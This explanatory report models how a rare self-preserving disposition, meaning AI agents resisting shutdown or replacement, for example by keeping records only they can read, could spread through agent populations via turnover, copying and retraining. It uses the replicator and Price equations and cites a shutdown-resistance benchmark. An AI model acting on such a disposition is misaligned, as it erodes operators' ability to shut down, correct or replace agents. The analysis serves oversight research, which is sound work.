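# How Fast a Rare Self-Preserving Disposition Could Spread Through a Population of AI Agents

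## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to apply to AI?

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a goal from a user, works out the steps towards it and carries them out. Most current agents are large language models with access to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Companies run large numbers of agents and regularly shut some down, copy others and install replacements. A comparable cycle of death and reproduction drives natural selection in living things, where an inherited trait becomes more common if it helps its carriers survive or reproduce. Several researchers have argued that selection could also act on AI agents, and that it could favour traits such as a tendency to avoid shutdown.

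Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000,000 agents, and one in 1,000 resists replacement slightly better than the rest, perhaps because it keeps records in a form that only it can read. Every month the company removes 10% of its ordinary agents but only 9.1% of the resistant ones, and it fills the gaps by copying the remaining agents without regard to type. After the first month, the 1,000 resistant agents become about 1,010, an increase too small to notice among a million. But the growth compounds at about 1% a month, so there are about 2,700 after 100 months. If nothing interrupts this growth, resistant agents eventually make up most of the million.

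The general claim has four premises:

1. Agents differ in the disposition: some carry it and others do not.
2. Successors inherit it, so that the successors of a carrier are likelier than other agents to be carriers.
3. Carriers grow faster than other agents, because operators remove them less often or copy them more often.
4. Enough rounds of replacement pass, with the second and third premises still true in each round.

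A self-preserving disposition ("the disposition" here) is a tendency to act in ways that lower an agent's chance of shutdown or replacement, or raise its chance of being copied, whether or not the agent intends this. Lo and Zhao (2026) argue in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that AI systems in general can become more prevalent if their behaviour leads to more replication, even if they have no intention to reproduce.

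Each premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose the company in the example never copies a running agent and instead fills its gaps with fresh installations, 1 in 1,000 of which are resistant. Resistant agents still last longer than the others, so their share rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 1,000, but then it stops rising.

### Population, share and growth

The *population* is the set of agents from which operators choose which to remove, copy or replace. One language model can run as thousands of separate agents, so the population might be all the running copies in one company, all the customised agents on a platform, or all the models on the market. A disposition could spread at one of these levels but not another. A *type* is a group of agents alike in the trait under study. Two types are enough here, carriers and non-carriers, although real agents would presumably have the disposition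 to varying degrees.

The *share*, p, is the fraction of the population that carries the disposition, and p0 is the share at the start. A *turnover period* is the time that one round of removal, copying and replacement takes. The *growth factor* of a type is the average number of agents it has next period for each agent it has now, counting both survivors and new copies. In the example, the growth factor is almost exactly 1 for non-carriers and 1.01 for carriers. The *advantage*, s, is the proportion by which the carriers' growth factor exceeds the non-carriers', here 0.01.

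Growth should be measured per unit of time, not per agent. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) describes a case in which every individual of two types splits into two offspring of its own kind, but one type splits every day and the other every two days. Every individual has the same number of offspring, yet the faster type takes over because its daily growth factor is 2, compared with about 1.41 for the slower type. For illustration, if the population starts with one fast individual and 999 slow ones, after 20 days there are 1,048,576 fast and 1,022,976 slow, and the fast type has just passed half.

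The slow type has also multiplied a thousandfold in those 20 days, but it has fallen from nearly the whole population to less than half of it. The claim is about a type's share of the population, not its absolute number. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the example of two bacterial strains growing freely in an excess of nutrients. Selection occurs between them if they divide at different speeds, even if neither crowds the other out. A type's share can also fall while its number rises. If carriers go from 1,000 to 5,000 while a product's growth takes the whole population from one million to ten million, there are five times as many carriers but their share has halved. A security team might reasonably worry more about the number of carriers than about their share.

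### Lewontin's conditions and Hendrycks's case

The idea that selection could act on machines is much older than today's agents. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted artificial organisms whose reproduction would be partly under conscious control and whose evolution would therefore be extremely rapid. To judge whether selection applies to a new kind of thing, most writers use the geneticist Richard Lewontin's three-part summary of Darwin's argument: individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in how much each contributes to future generations. These principles can be applied to software because Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance. He remarked that cultural inheritance would do as well as genes.

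In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the fullest attempt to apply the three conditions to AI. He calls them variation, retention and differential fitness, and argues that AI development meets all of them. His critics dispute his further conclusion that selection will favour selfish AI, but the conditions can be examined without accepting it.

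On variation, he expects many AI agents rather than a single dominant one, because individuals will adapt a general model to their own needs, corporations will want agents that maximise profit, and armed forces will build their own. He adds that a varied group of systems tends to make more accurate decisions than one system alone, which gives developers a reason to keep several. These arguments support variety in general, whereas the first premise needs variety in self-preservation. The gap is small, because a million agents with different instructions, tools and memories are unlikely to all be equally easy to remove.

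Retention means that each new version resembles the one before it. In Hendrycks's account, any similarity is enough. He considers this condition easily met, since developers can copy an agent, modify an earlier version or train a new agent to imitate an old one. Even a model trained from scratch usually reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before.

The second premise requires more than that. Godfrey-Smith explains that heredity is comparative, meaning that offspring must resemble their own parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the parents' generation. Hendrycks uses Google's steady revision of its Chrome browser as an example. Each new version resembles the last, so the design persists, but an update that reaches every computer also erases any differences between installed copies. If companies update agents in the same way, next year's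 agents may closely resemble this year's while a quirk found in 1 agent in 1,000 disappears. In an appendix, Hendrycks follows Godfrey-Smith in giving a stricter version of the conditions, which requires the variation itself to carry over.

For differential fitness, he points out that people will copy and imitate some AIs more than others. In an example close to the one above, one AI is simple to deactivate, and another is so integrated into daily operations that switching it off is inconvenient. The first is much more likely to be switched off, which leaves the second to propagate. This is plausible if everything else is equal, but an operator might also avoid installing the second kind again.

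The stricter version requires that the trait covary with how much information an individual leaves behind, and that the trait cause part of that covariance. Suppose the resistant agents in the small case were also the best at their work, and the company kept them for that reason alone. Their share would still rise, but the company could remove the resistance and keep the good work, so the rise would be little evidence that resistance spreads by its own effect.

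Lewontin's third principle, that fitness is heritable, also needs a correction here. Godfrey-Smith observes that the trait, rather than fitness, must be heritable. If tall people have more children and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height no longer affects how many children people have after that. That is enough for one round of change, but compounding needs the advantage to recur each round, which is why the fourth premise requires the other two to keep holding. If the advantage vanishes once operators learn to spot resistant agents, the share of those agents rises slightly and then stops growing.

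None of these conditions requires AI to escape human control. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The company in the small case is a breeder, since it decides every removal and every copy. The resistant agents still spread because the company removes them slightly less often than it would have chosen to.

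### Possible agents and deployed agents

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich) rightly separates the argument from selection from a better-known argument for self-preservation in AI, which starts from an agent's goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced systems will have certain drives unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's lecture on the paper, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being switched off because it could then play no more chess. Later writers often claim that staying in operation helps an agent achieve most goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes "most" precise by imagining an agent with randomly generated goals, where the random draw favours no outcome over another and rules out no assignment of values. Such a draw represents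 ignorance about the agent, but deployed agents have been through several filters. Developers trained them towards certain behaviour, testers rejected some, customers chose among the rest, and operators have been removing and copying them ever since. The goals that remain may look nothing like a random draw. Filtering can make self-preservation rarer than it would be among random agents, as when a developer screens out agents that resist shutdown, or more common, as when turnover spares agents that are hard to remove. So even a proof that most possible goals favour self-preservation would not establish how many deployed agents act on it. And if only a few possible goals favoured it, agents with those goals could still come to dominate a population through turnover.

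### The missing time scale

Boudry and Friederich stress that Lewontin's conditions are minimal and that a population can meet them to a greater or lesser degree, so meeting them settles less than it may seem to. Much of the recent dispute is about degree. Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thinks Müller and his co-authors overstate how close it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that the stakes call for precaution even without scientific certainty. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) objects that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to use in governance until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

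Hendrycks gives the conditions but no time scale. He says that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and speculates that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime. He doesn't estimate how many generations a rare disposition would need to spread. That depends on its starting share and the size of its advantage, and he gives no figure for either.

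How fast a variant spreads depends strongly on the size of its advantage. Lewontin cites a case in *Oenothera*, the evening primrose, where pollen carrying one version of a gene outcompetes pollen carrying the other by 2.7 to 1. Unopposed, that advantage would cut the frequency of the losing version tenfold in 2.3 generations. With a hypothetical 1% advantage, the same formula gives about 231 generations. Both cases satisfy all three conditions. Those 231 generations would take nearly four and a half years for agents replaced weekly and less than ten days for agents replaced hourly.

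## How many periods does a rare disposition need to reach half the population?

If one agent in a million carries the disposition and carriers have a 1% advantage, they need about 1,388 turnover periods to reach half the population. A 10% advantage reduces this to about 145 periods, and a 100% advantage to about 20. These calculations are illustrative, but the method is standard in population genetics and assumes only that there are two types growing at different steady rates.

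### The replicator equation

Suppose a population contains C carriers and D non-carriers. The growth factor is w for non-carriers and w(1 + s) for carriers. The next period therefore starts with Cw(1 + s) carriers and Dw non-carriers. The carriers' new share, p′, is their number divided by the total:

p′ = Cw(1 + s) / [Cw(1 + s) + Dw]

The w cancels. Since p = C/(C + D), dividing the top and bottom by C + D gives

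p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

This is the discrete replicator equation for two types. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) gives the version for any number of types, in which a type's new share is its old share times its growth factor, divided by the population's average growth factor. With two types and w = 1, that average is 1 + sp.

In the earlier example, 90.9% of the resistant agents and 90% of the others survive each month. Copying then enlarges both groups by the same proportion, so the 1% advantage comes entirely from the ratio of their survival rates, 0.909/0.9 = 1.01.

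Because w cancels, the shares change in the same way whether the population as a whole is growing or shrinking. *Models of Selection*, a University of British Columbia lecture, illustrates this with two cases that have very different survival rates. In both, the weaker type survives at two-thirds the rate of the stronger, so the shares change identically. Similarly, if a company kept 50% of its ordinary agents and 50.5% of its resistant agents each month, the resistant agents would have a 1% advantage.

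Using the ratio of two growth rates to measure s can overstate it. If carriers increase by 2% a month and other agents by 1%, the carriers' growth rate is twice as high, but s is only 1.02/1.01 − 1, or about 1%. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, criticises biologists for reporting this ratio as if it measured the strength of selection. For cells that reproduce by splitting in two, the mistake inflates the advantage per generation by a factor of about 1.44. A report that one kind of agent was "growing twice as fast" as another could be misread in the same way.

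### Odds and the time formula

The share is awkward to follow over many periods because the denominator, 1 + sp, changes every time. The odds avoid this problem. The non-carriers' new share is (1 − p)/(1 + sp), so when the carriers' new share is divided by it, the denominator drops out:

p′/(1 − p′) = (1 + s) × p/(1 − p)

The odds multiply by 1 + s every period, whatever the share happens to be. After t periods they have multiplied by (1 + s) to the power t. Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition, so the natural logarithm of the odds, or log odds, rises by ln(1 + s) each period. The time needed to go from a share p0 to a share p1 is the difference in log odds divided by the size of that step:

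t = [ln(p1/(1 − p1)) − ln(p0/(1 − p0))] / ln(1 + s)

When carriers make up half the population, the odds are 1 and the log odds are 0. At one in a million, the odds are 1 to 999,999 and the log odds are about −13.816. A 1% advantage adds about 0.00995 to the log odds each period, so carriers need about 1,388 periods (13.816 ÷ 0.00995) to reach half the population. For the company in the example, where carriers start at 1 in 1,000, the same calculation gives 694 months, or nearly 58 years.

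*Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026) describes log odds as the natural coordinates for the replicator equation. A constant advantage changes a disposition's log odds by the same amount in every period, and log odds can take any value, while shares have to stay between 0 and 1.

The same arithmetic appears in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In Harper's account of the parallel, the share corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, and the growth factor to the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a million, about 1,388 independent observations, each 1% more likely if it is true than if it is false, would bring it to even odds. Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and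 Misspecified Models* (2009) treats Bayesian updating as an especially simple case of the replicator equation, because the growth factors do not depend on the shares. The time formula relies on the same simplification.

### How the wait depends on the start and the advantage

Periods needed to reach half the population, for three starting shares (illustrative calculations):

| Advantage per period (s) | From 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in a million | From 1 in a billion |
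|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 | 1,388 | 2,083 |
| 5% | 142 | 283 | 425 |
| 10% | 72 | 145 | 217 |
| 50% | 17 | 34 | 51 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The time a rare disposition needs to reach half the population depends only logarithmically on its starting frequency. ICTS's *Population Genetics Course*, a set of notes from the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bangalore, calls this a very important point. With a 1% advantage, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers takes about 694 periods to rise a thousandfold, wherever it starts. A disposition that starts in 1 in 1,000 agents needs one such rise to reach half the population. Starting from one in a million takes twice as long, and starting from one in a billion takes three times as long.

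*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves that selection among fixed types can take arbitrarily long if the best type is rare enough at the start. But rarity alone causes a very long wait only when the starting share is extremely small. For the wait to be ten times as long as it is from one in a million, the disposition would have to start at 1 in 10^60. That would require a population of at least 10^60 agents, which is impossible. Starting from one agent in a billion, a disposition with a 1% advantage would reach half the population in 2,083 periods.

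The size of the advantage matters much more. When s is small, ln(1 + s) is almost equal to s, so the wait is close to ln(1/p0) divided by s, an approximation given in Barton (2016), a set of lecture notes on selection. Halving s therefore roughly doubles the wait. If the disposition starts at one in a million, cutting the advantage from 10% to 5% lengthens the wait from 145 periods to 283. Halving a large advantage has less effect. A cut from 100% to 50% lengthens the wait from 20 periods to 34, because ln 1.5 is more than half of ln 2.

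Reducing the carriers' advantage can delay the spread more than reducing their number. Suppose carriers start at one in a million with a 1% advantage, and a developer can either screen out 99.9% of them before deployment or halve their advantage afterwards. Screening adds 694 periods to the time they take to reach half the population, while halving the advantage adds about 1,380. A second halving would add about 2,800 more, but a second, equally effective round of screening would again add only 694. Like screening, a one-off purge delays the spread without changing its rate afterwards. Removing 90% of the carriers delays it by about 231 periods if their advantage is 1%, but by only 24 if it is 10%.

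### The advantage needed to spread in a given time

The formula also works in reverse. If the number of periods is known, the advantage needed is

1 + s = [(final odds) / (starting odds)]^(1/t)

Advantage per period needed to reach half the population (illustrative calculations):

| Periods available | From 1 in 1,000 | From 1 in a million | From 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 298% | 694% |
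| 100 | 7.2% | 15% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Carriers need a growth factor nearly four times that of other agents to go from one in a million to half the population in ten periods. In a population of fixed size, their number would almost quadruple every period while they are rare, and an operator who knew what to look for would have a good chance of noticing. Over 1,000 periods, a growth factor 1.4% higher is enough, and that could come from an unintended and unmeasured difference in removal rates.

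Even in a chemostat, a laboratory vessel that keeps growing conditions nearly constant, experimenters struggle to detect advantages below about 0.5% per generation between strains of bacteria, according to UBC. An advantage of 0.5% per period would still carry a type from one in a million to half the population in about 2,770 periods. Failing to find a difference between two kinds of agent is therefore weak evidence against eventual spread over thousands of periods. If there will be only 50 periods, the same failure is quite reassuring, since an undetected advantage of 0.5% would raise the odds by just 28%.

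### Why the share looks flat for most of the run

From the replicator equation, the change in the share over one period is sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp). When s is small the denominator is close to 1, and it makes little difference whether turnover comes in rounds or as a steady trickle. The continuous form of the equation is then

dp/dt = sp(1 − p)

Its solution is the logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

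p(t) = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p0)/p0) × e^(−st)]

Growth is slow at the start because there are few carriers to copy (the factor p), and slow again at the end because few non-carriers are left to replace (the factor 1 − p). It is fastest when the share is exactly half. With a 1% advantage, the share then rises by about a quarter of a percentage point per period. That is 250,000 times as fast as when the share is one in a million, although the odds grow by 1% per period in both cases.

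The continuous form is accurate only for small advantages. With an advantage of s = 1%, it gives 1,382 periods from a starting share of one in a million, close to the exact 1,388. With s = 100%, it gives 14 periods instead of 20 because it compounds growth within each period. Replacing s with ln(1 + s) removes the discrepancy.

Halfway through the 1,388 periods, the odds have multiplied by about 1,000, and the share is 1 in 1,000. In a population of a million, one carrier has become a thousand. An observer who drew a straight line through the starting share and this one would expect the disposition to need almost 350,000 more periods to reach half the population, when it actually needs 694.

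Regular checks might not help much at this stage. An auditor who examined 10,000 agents at the halfway point would expect to find ten carriers, and twelve periods later would expect to find eleven. The share passes 1% at about period 927, two-thirds of the way through, and 10% at about period 1,168. It then takes only 221 periods to reach half, and another 221 to reach 90%.

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty with drug resistance. In *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases*, Hastings, Hardy and colleagues (2020) plot a resistant malaria strain that starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and has an advantage of 7% per generation. By the time formula, the strain takes about 136 generations to reach half the parasite population, or nearly 23 years at the six generations a year they assume. It stays below 1% for the first 68 generations.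 They note that for much of the time its frequency is too low to detect in practice.

Their remedy is to plot the log odds, which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line whose slope gives the advantage. Researchers can then estimate the slope over 10 to 15 generations, when resistant infections are common enough to count reliably, and extrapolate to the rest of the history. They could do the same with agents if they could tell which ones carry the disposition. For example, if the share rose from 10% to 12% in ten periods, the advantage would be about 2.1% per period. If that advantage stayed the same throughout, the share would have been one in a million about 570 periods before the first count and would reach half about 97 periods after the second.

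### A published example

Lo and Zhao apply this kind of compounding to AI in their paper on coevolution. They compare aligned AI instances, which use part of their resources to serve humans, with self-directed ones, which put everything into their own replication. An instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. Self-direction is a self-preserving disposition, as this report uses the term, because it makes an instance more likely to be copied.

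In the example, helping humans reduces an aligned instance's replication by 5% in each AI generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment. The example assumes 50 AI generations per human generation, so after one human generation the relative abundance of aligned instances has fallen to 0.95^50, or about 0.077, of its initial value.

Relative abundance is the ratio of aligned to self-directed instances, so the 0.077 multiplies that ratio, not the aligned share of the population. If the two types start in equal numbers, aligned instances make up about 7% of the population after 50 generations. If self-directed instances start at one in a million, they number only about 13 in a million after the same 50 generations. Their advantage per generation is 1/0.95 − 1, or roughly 5.3%, so they need about 269 AI generations to reach half. At 50 AI generations per human generation of 25 to 30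 years, that takes roughly 135 to 160 years. The example therefore describes a rapid loss of alignment only if self-directed instances are already fairly common.

The result also assumes that humans no longer control which systems replicate, that humans help failed systems recover regardless of how those systems behaved, and that failures hitting many instances at once are rare. The 5% cost is a chosen value, and Lo and Zhao say their model's parameters are difficult to estimate. The figure of 0.077 shows how a 5% cost compounds, but it is not a forecast of how fast real systems will change.

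### The assumptions behind the formula

The time formula assumes that s is constant, that every successor of a carrier inherits the disposition, that no new carriers arrive from outside, and that the population is large.

A constant advantage is a reasonable assumption in a constant environment. UBC describes an experiment by Dykhuizen and Dean in which two strains of the bacterium *E. coli* competed in a chemostat. When lactose was the limiting nutrient, one strain had a disadvantage of 3.3% per generation, and the log of the ratio between the strains changed at a constant rate. With glucose instead, the experimenters found no significant difference between the strains.

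A trait's advantage can depend heavily on its setting. In malaria simulations by Hastings and colleagues, one level of drug resistance gave an advantage of 5.6% per generation when 15% of people were infected, but only 0.5% when 1.5% were. Starting from one in a million, resistance would take about 254 generations to reach half the parasite population at the first rate and about 2,770 at the second. An agent's advantage similarly depends on its setting, which changes whenever an operator adopts a new rule for choosing which agents to remove. The advantage may also change as carriers become more common.

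If s varies over time for reasons unrelated to the share, the calculation uses the sum of ln(1 + s) over all periods. The wait is then longer than if s stayed constant at its average. For example, if carriers alternate between gaining 10% in one period and losing 8% in the next, their average advantage is 1%, but each pair of periods multiplies the odds by 1.10 × 0.92, or 1.012. The share takes about 2,316 periods to go from one in a million to half, compared with 1,388 at a steady 1%. Lo and Zhao similarly prove that, in a randomly changing environment, the expected time for a rare type to overtake a common one is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage divided by the difference in average log growth.

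Perfect inheritance is a stronger assumption for AI than for bacteria. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, points out that advanced AIs may design descendants that have little in common with them after just one generation. If some successors lose the disposition, the odds grow more slowly than the formula implies and may not grow at all. While the disposition is rare, new carriers from outside can raise its share even if it gives no advantage.

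The formula requires a large population because a growth factor is an average. If a million agents include a single carrier with a growth factor of 1.01, an operator may well remove it before anyone copies it, and the disposition then disappears despite its advantage. The same share of a billion agents is 1,000 carriers, and the formula predicts what will happen to them much more accurately.

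## Do an agent's successors inherit the disposition?

The time formula assumes that every successor of a carrier is also a carrier, but an AI agent's successors may not inherit the disposition at all. If a company replaces lost agents with fresh installations, a disposition that doubles an agent's lifetime may never get past 0.2% of the population, whereas it can reach half the population in under eleven years if the company copies running agents instead. The calculations below give both figures and differ only in whether successors inherit the disposition.

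### Selection and transmission

The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from imperfect inheritance. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, and z̄ is the population average. An agent's relative fitness, w, is its growth factor divided by the average growth factor. Δz is the average trait value of an agent's successors minus the agent's own. The first term, selection, is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term, transmission, is the average of Δz, with more weight on agents that leave many successors.

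A surviving agent counts as one of its own successors, as it does in the growth factor. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* uses the same convention for organisms.

Suppose a company runs three agents. Agent A carries the disposition (z = 1), while B and C do not (z = 0). The company replaces C with a copy of A. A then has two successors, itself and the copy, while B has one and C has none, so their relative fitnesses (w) are 2, 1 and 0. The average of w × z is 2/3, and the product of the averages of w and z is 1 × 1/3, so the covariance is 1/3. If the copy is faithful, the transmission term is zero and the share of carriers rises from 1/3 to 2/3.

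Suppose instead that the company retrains the copy and this removes the disposition. A's successors now average 0.5, so Δz is −0.5 for A. The transmission term is 2 × (−0.5)/3 = −1/3, which cancels the selection term. The company still has one carrier among three agents, although it favoured A's lineage just as strongly as before.

In a large population where agents either carry the disposition or do not, the covariance is sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp). This is the change per period that the replicator equation gives, so the time formula assumes that the transmission term is zero. Gardner stresses that the Price equation defines the parts of a change rather than predicting it, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, adds that the equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds. It is still useful for checking arguments about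 AI, because evidence that some agents avoid shutdown bears only on the covariance term, and showing that the disposition will spread also requires evidence about the transmission term.

### Rare carriers and rare expression

A finding that agents resist shutdown 1% of the time could mean that 1% of the agents always resist, or that every agent is a copy of a single model that resists at random in 1% of cases.

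Suppose each population has a million agents. Every month the operator tries to shut down 100,000 randomly chosen agents in each, and replaces those it deletes with copies of agents still running. About 1,000 of the 100,000 survive in each population, in the first because they are carriers and in the second because they happen to resist, so the operator's logs for the month look the same.

After that the two populations diverge. In the first, carriers now make up 1.11% of the agents. Their advantage is 1/0.9 − 1, or about 11% a month, and they pass half the population in the 44th month. In the second, the 1,000 survivors are no different from the 99,000 deleted agents. Like every other agent, they have a 1% chance of resisting the next shutdown, so the rate is still 1% after 44 months.

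Every agent in the second population has the same probability of resisting, 0.01. That probability is the trait z in the Price equation, and because it doesn't vary, its covariance with fitness is zero, which makes the selection term zero.

Memory can change this. If an agent keeps a record of having resisted, and reading it later makes the agent resist more often, then the surviving agents do differ from the deleted ones. The difference can spread if the operator copies the record along with the agent. If new copies start with an empty memory, the difference lasts only as long as the original agents.

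Copies of one model can also differ because they do different work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and counted how often each model failed to stop. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with downloadable weights, failed to stop in 0.9% of the tests on one set of coding tasks and in 11.7% on another. Agents given the second kind of work would presumably survive more often. But if the operator assigns the jobs, an agent that replaces another takes over its job, whichever agent the replacement was copied from. The number of agents with the higher rate then depends on the number of jobs of the second kind, so selection cannot increase it.

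### Who fills a freed slot?

Suppose again that a company removes 10% of its ordinary agents each month and removes carriers at half that rate, so the carriers' persistence advantage, e, is 0.5. Carriers start at 1 in 1,000. If the company replaces each removed agent with a copy of a surviving one, the ratio of carriers to ordinary agents grows by 0.95/0.90 − 1, or 5.6%, a month, and carriers reach half the population in about 128 months.

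Now suppose the company fills every gap with a fresh installation from the developer, and a fraction m of these carry the disposition by chance. Call m the fresh-carrier rate and d the ordinary removal rate. In each period, a fraction d(1 − e) of the carriers' slots become free, and a non-carrier takes 1 − m of those. The population therefore loses carriers from p × d(1 − e)(1 − m) of its slots. It gains them in (1 − p) × d × m of its slots, where an ordinary agent has made way for a fresh carrier. The share stops changing when the two flows are equal:

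p × d(1 − e)(1 − m) = (1 − p) × d × m

The removal rate cancels. Rearranging gives the odds at which the population settles, and then the share:

p/(1 − p) = [m/(1 − m)] × [1/(1 − e)]

p = m/(1 − e(1 − m))

Carriers last 1/(1 − e) times as long as other agents, so the odds that a running agent is a carrier are 1/(1 − e) times the odds for a new installation. This increase does not compound, because a carrier's longer life does not make the next installation any more likely to be a carrier.

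Settled share with fresh installations, when 0.1% of them are carriers and the company removes 10% of ordinary agents a month (illustrative calculations):

| Persistence advantage (e) | Carriers' lifetime, relative to others | Settled share | Months to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.2% | 13.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 1% | 68 |
| 0.99 | 100 times | 9% | 630 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 times | 50% | 3,467 |
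| 1 | never removed | 100% | 6,931 |

If the company never manages to remove a carrier, e = 1 and the formula gives a share of 100%. Carriers then keep every slot they enter, so they eventually fill the whole population even though nobody copies them. Each month, fresh carriers take over only 1 in 10,000 of the remaining ordinary slots. From a start of 1 in 1,000, carriers need about 6,920 months, or 577 years, to reach half the population. If the company copied its surviving agents instead, carriers that it never removed would reach half in 66 months.

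A company might do some of each. Let c be the fraction of gaps that it fills by copying running agents. While carriers are rare, and if agents are removed steadily, a few at a time, carriers lose a fraction d(1 − e) per unit of time through removal and gain a fraction cd through copying. They multiply only if c is greater than 1 − e. When carriers last twice as long as other agents, more than half of all replacements must be copies of running agents for carriers to spread. If the company fills 80% of gaps with copies, and almost none of its fresh installations are carriers, their share of the population settles at 75%. In the example where the company removed 10% of ordinary agents and 9.1% of resistant ones, e is 0.09, so more than 91% of replacements must be copies, and a modest proportion of fresh installations is enough to stop a disposition with such a small advantage from spreading.

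The rate at which new carriers of the disposition appear may change. A developer reintroduces inheritance if it builds its next version from the agents that lasted longest or trains that version on their output.

### How much retraining stops the spread?

Copies of running agents can also lose the disposition. Let u be the loss rate, the fraction of carriers' successors that lose it each period, for example because the developer retrains them. The replicator equation becomes

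p′ = p(1 + s)(1 − u) / (1 + sp)

While carriers are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the disposition spreads only if (1 + s)(1 − u) is greater than 1. Put another way, s must be greater than u/(1 − u). If it is, the share rises until the denominator equals (1 + s)(1 − u), and it settles at

p = 1 − u(1 + s)/s

With an advantage of 5% and a loss rate of 1%, the disposition's share of the population settles at 79%. Starting from one in a million, it reaches half in about 365 periods, compared with 283 when every successor inherits the disposition. With a loss rate of 4%, the share settles at 16%, and at 5% the disposition dies out.

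A one-off purge only delays the spread, whereas repeated retraining can therefore stop it, even if the retraining doesn't happen every period. Suppose a developer retrains all the agents once every 100 periods and removes the disposition from 90% of carriers each time. The disposition must then grow tenfold between retrainings to remain as common as before. That takes an advantage of 2.3% per period, and a disposition with a smaller advantage eventually disappears.

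*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes this kind of outcome in general terms, as a balance between improvement through selection and decay in transmission. Because of this balance, the disposition with the largest advantage does not always spread fastest. One with a 5% advantage and a 4% loss rate grows by 0.8% per period while rare, whereas one with a 2% advantage and a 0.5% loss rate grows by 1.5%. Harris reviews the biological version, survival of the flattest, in which a type of modest fitness outcompetes a fitter one whose offspring are more easily harmed by mutation. Experiments on viruses have confirmed it. Among AI agents, retraining might favour mild forms of self-preservation that are hard to train away over blatant forms that are easy to remove.

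### A disfavoured trait that keeps reappearing

Operators may well remove carriers faster than other agents, but the disposition can still persist if new carriers keep arriving. Suppose a company replaces 10% of its agents each month, almost all with copies of running agents, and 0.1% of the replacements are new carriers not copied from existing ones. These add 0.01% of the population each month. If the carriers' growth factor is 5% lower than that of other agents, selection removes about 5% of carriers each month. Gains and losses balance when carriers make up 0.2% of the population.

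In general, the share settles near md/k, where k is the carriers' disadvantage, provided the result is small. Doubling the disadvantage halves the share but never brings it to zero. Frank mentions that geneticists can use the same kind of model to predict how common a disease-causing mutation will be. In a population made up entirely of fresh installations, the earlier formula still applies, with a negative e. If operators remove carriers ten times as fast as other agents, the share settles at about a tenth of m.

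Such a remnant gives the disposition a head start if conditions change. If the company relaxes its checks and carriers gain a 1% advantage, they need about 624 periods to grow from 0.2% to half the population, less than half the time they would need starting from one in a million.

### What models inherit from other models

Developers make most new models by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, so models have parents and siblings. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces these family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. It compares the models' metadata, such as licence, languages and intended task, and finds that relatives are much more alike than models paired at random, so these features, at least, pass the comparative test of heredity.

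The features also changed quickly. The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and the task differed in 23%. If a disposition disappeared at those rates, it would need an advantage of about 18% or 30%, respectively, per fine-tuning step to spread. Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which random copying errors would not produce. Laufer and colleagues conclude that developers tend to change models in the same direction. Metadata labels are very different from behaviours, and developers don't fine-tune models to preserve their licences. But the pattern suggests that the transmission term for AI models may be large and systematic, whereas simple models of mutation treat it as small and random.

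Experiments on subliminal learning bear more directly on behaviour. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Experimenters instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard every output that contains anything besides numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats. A trait can therefore pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it, and a developer who filters the data might not stop it.

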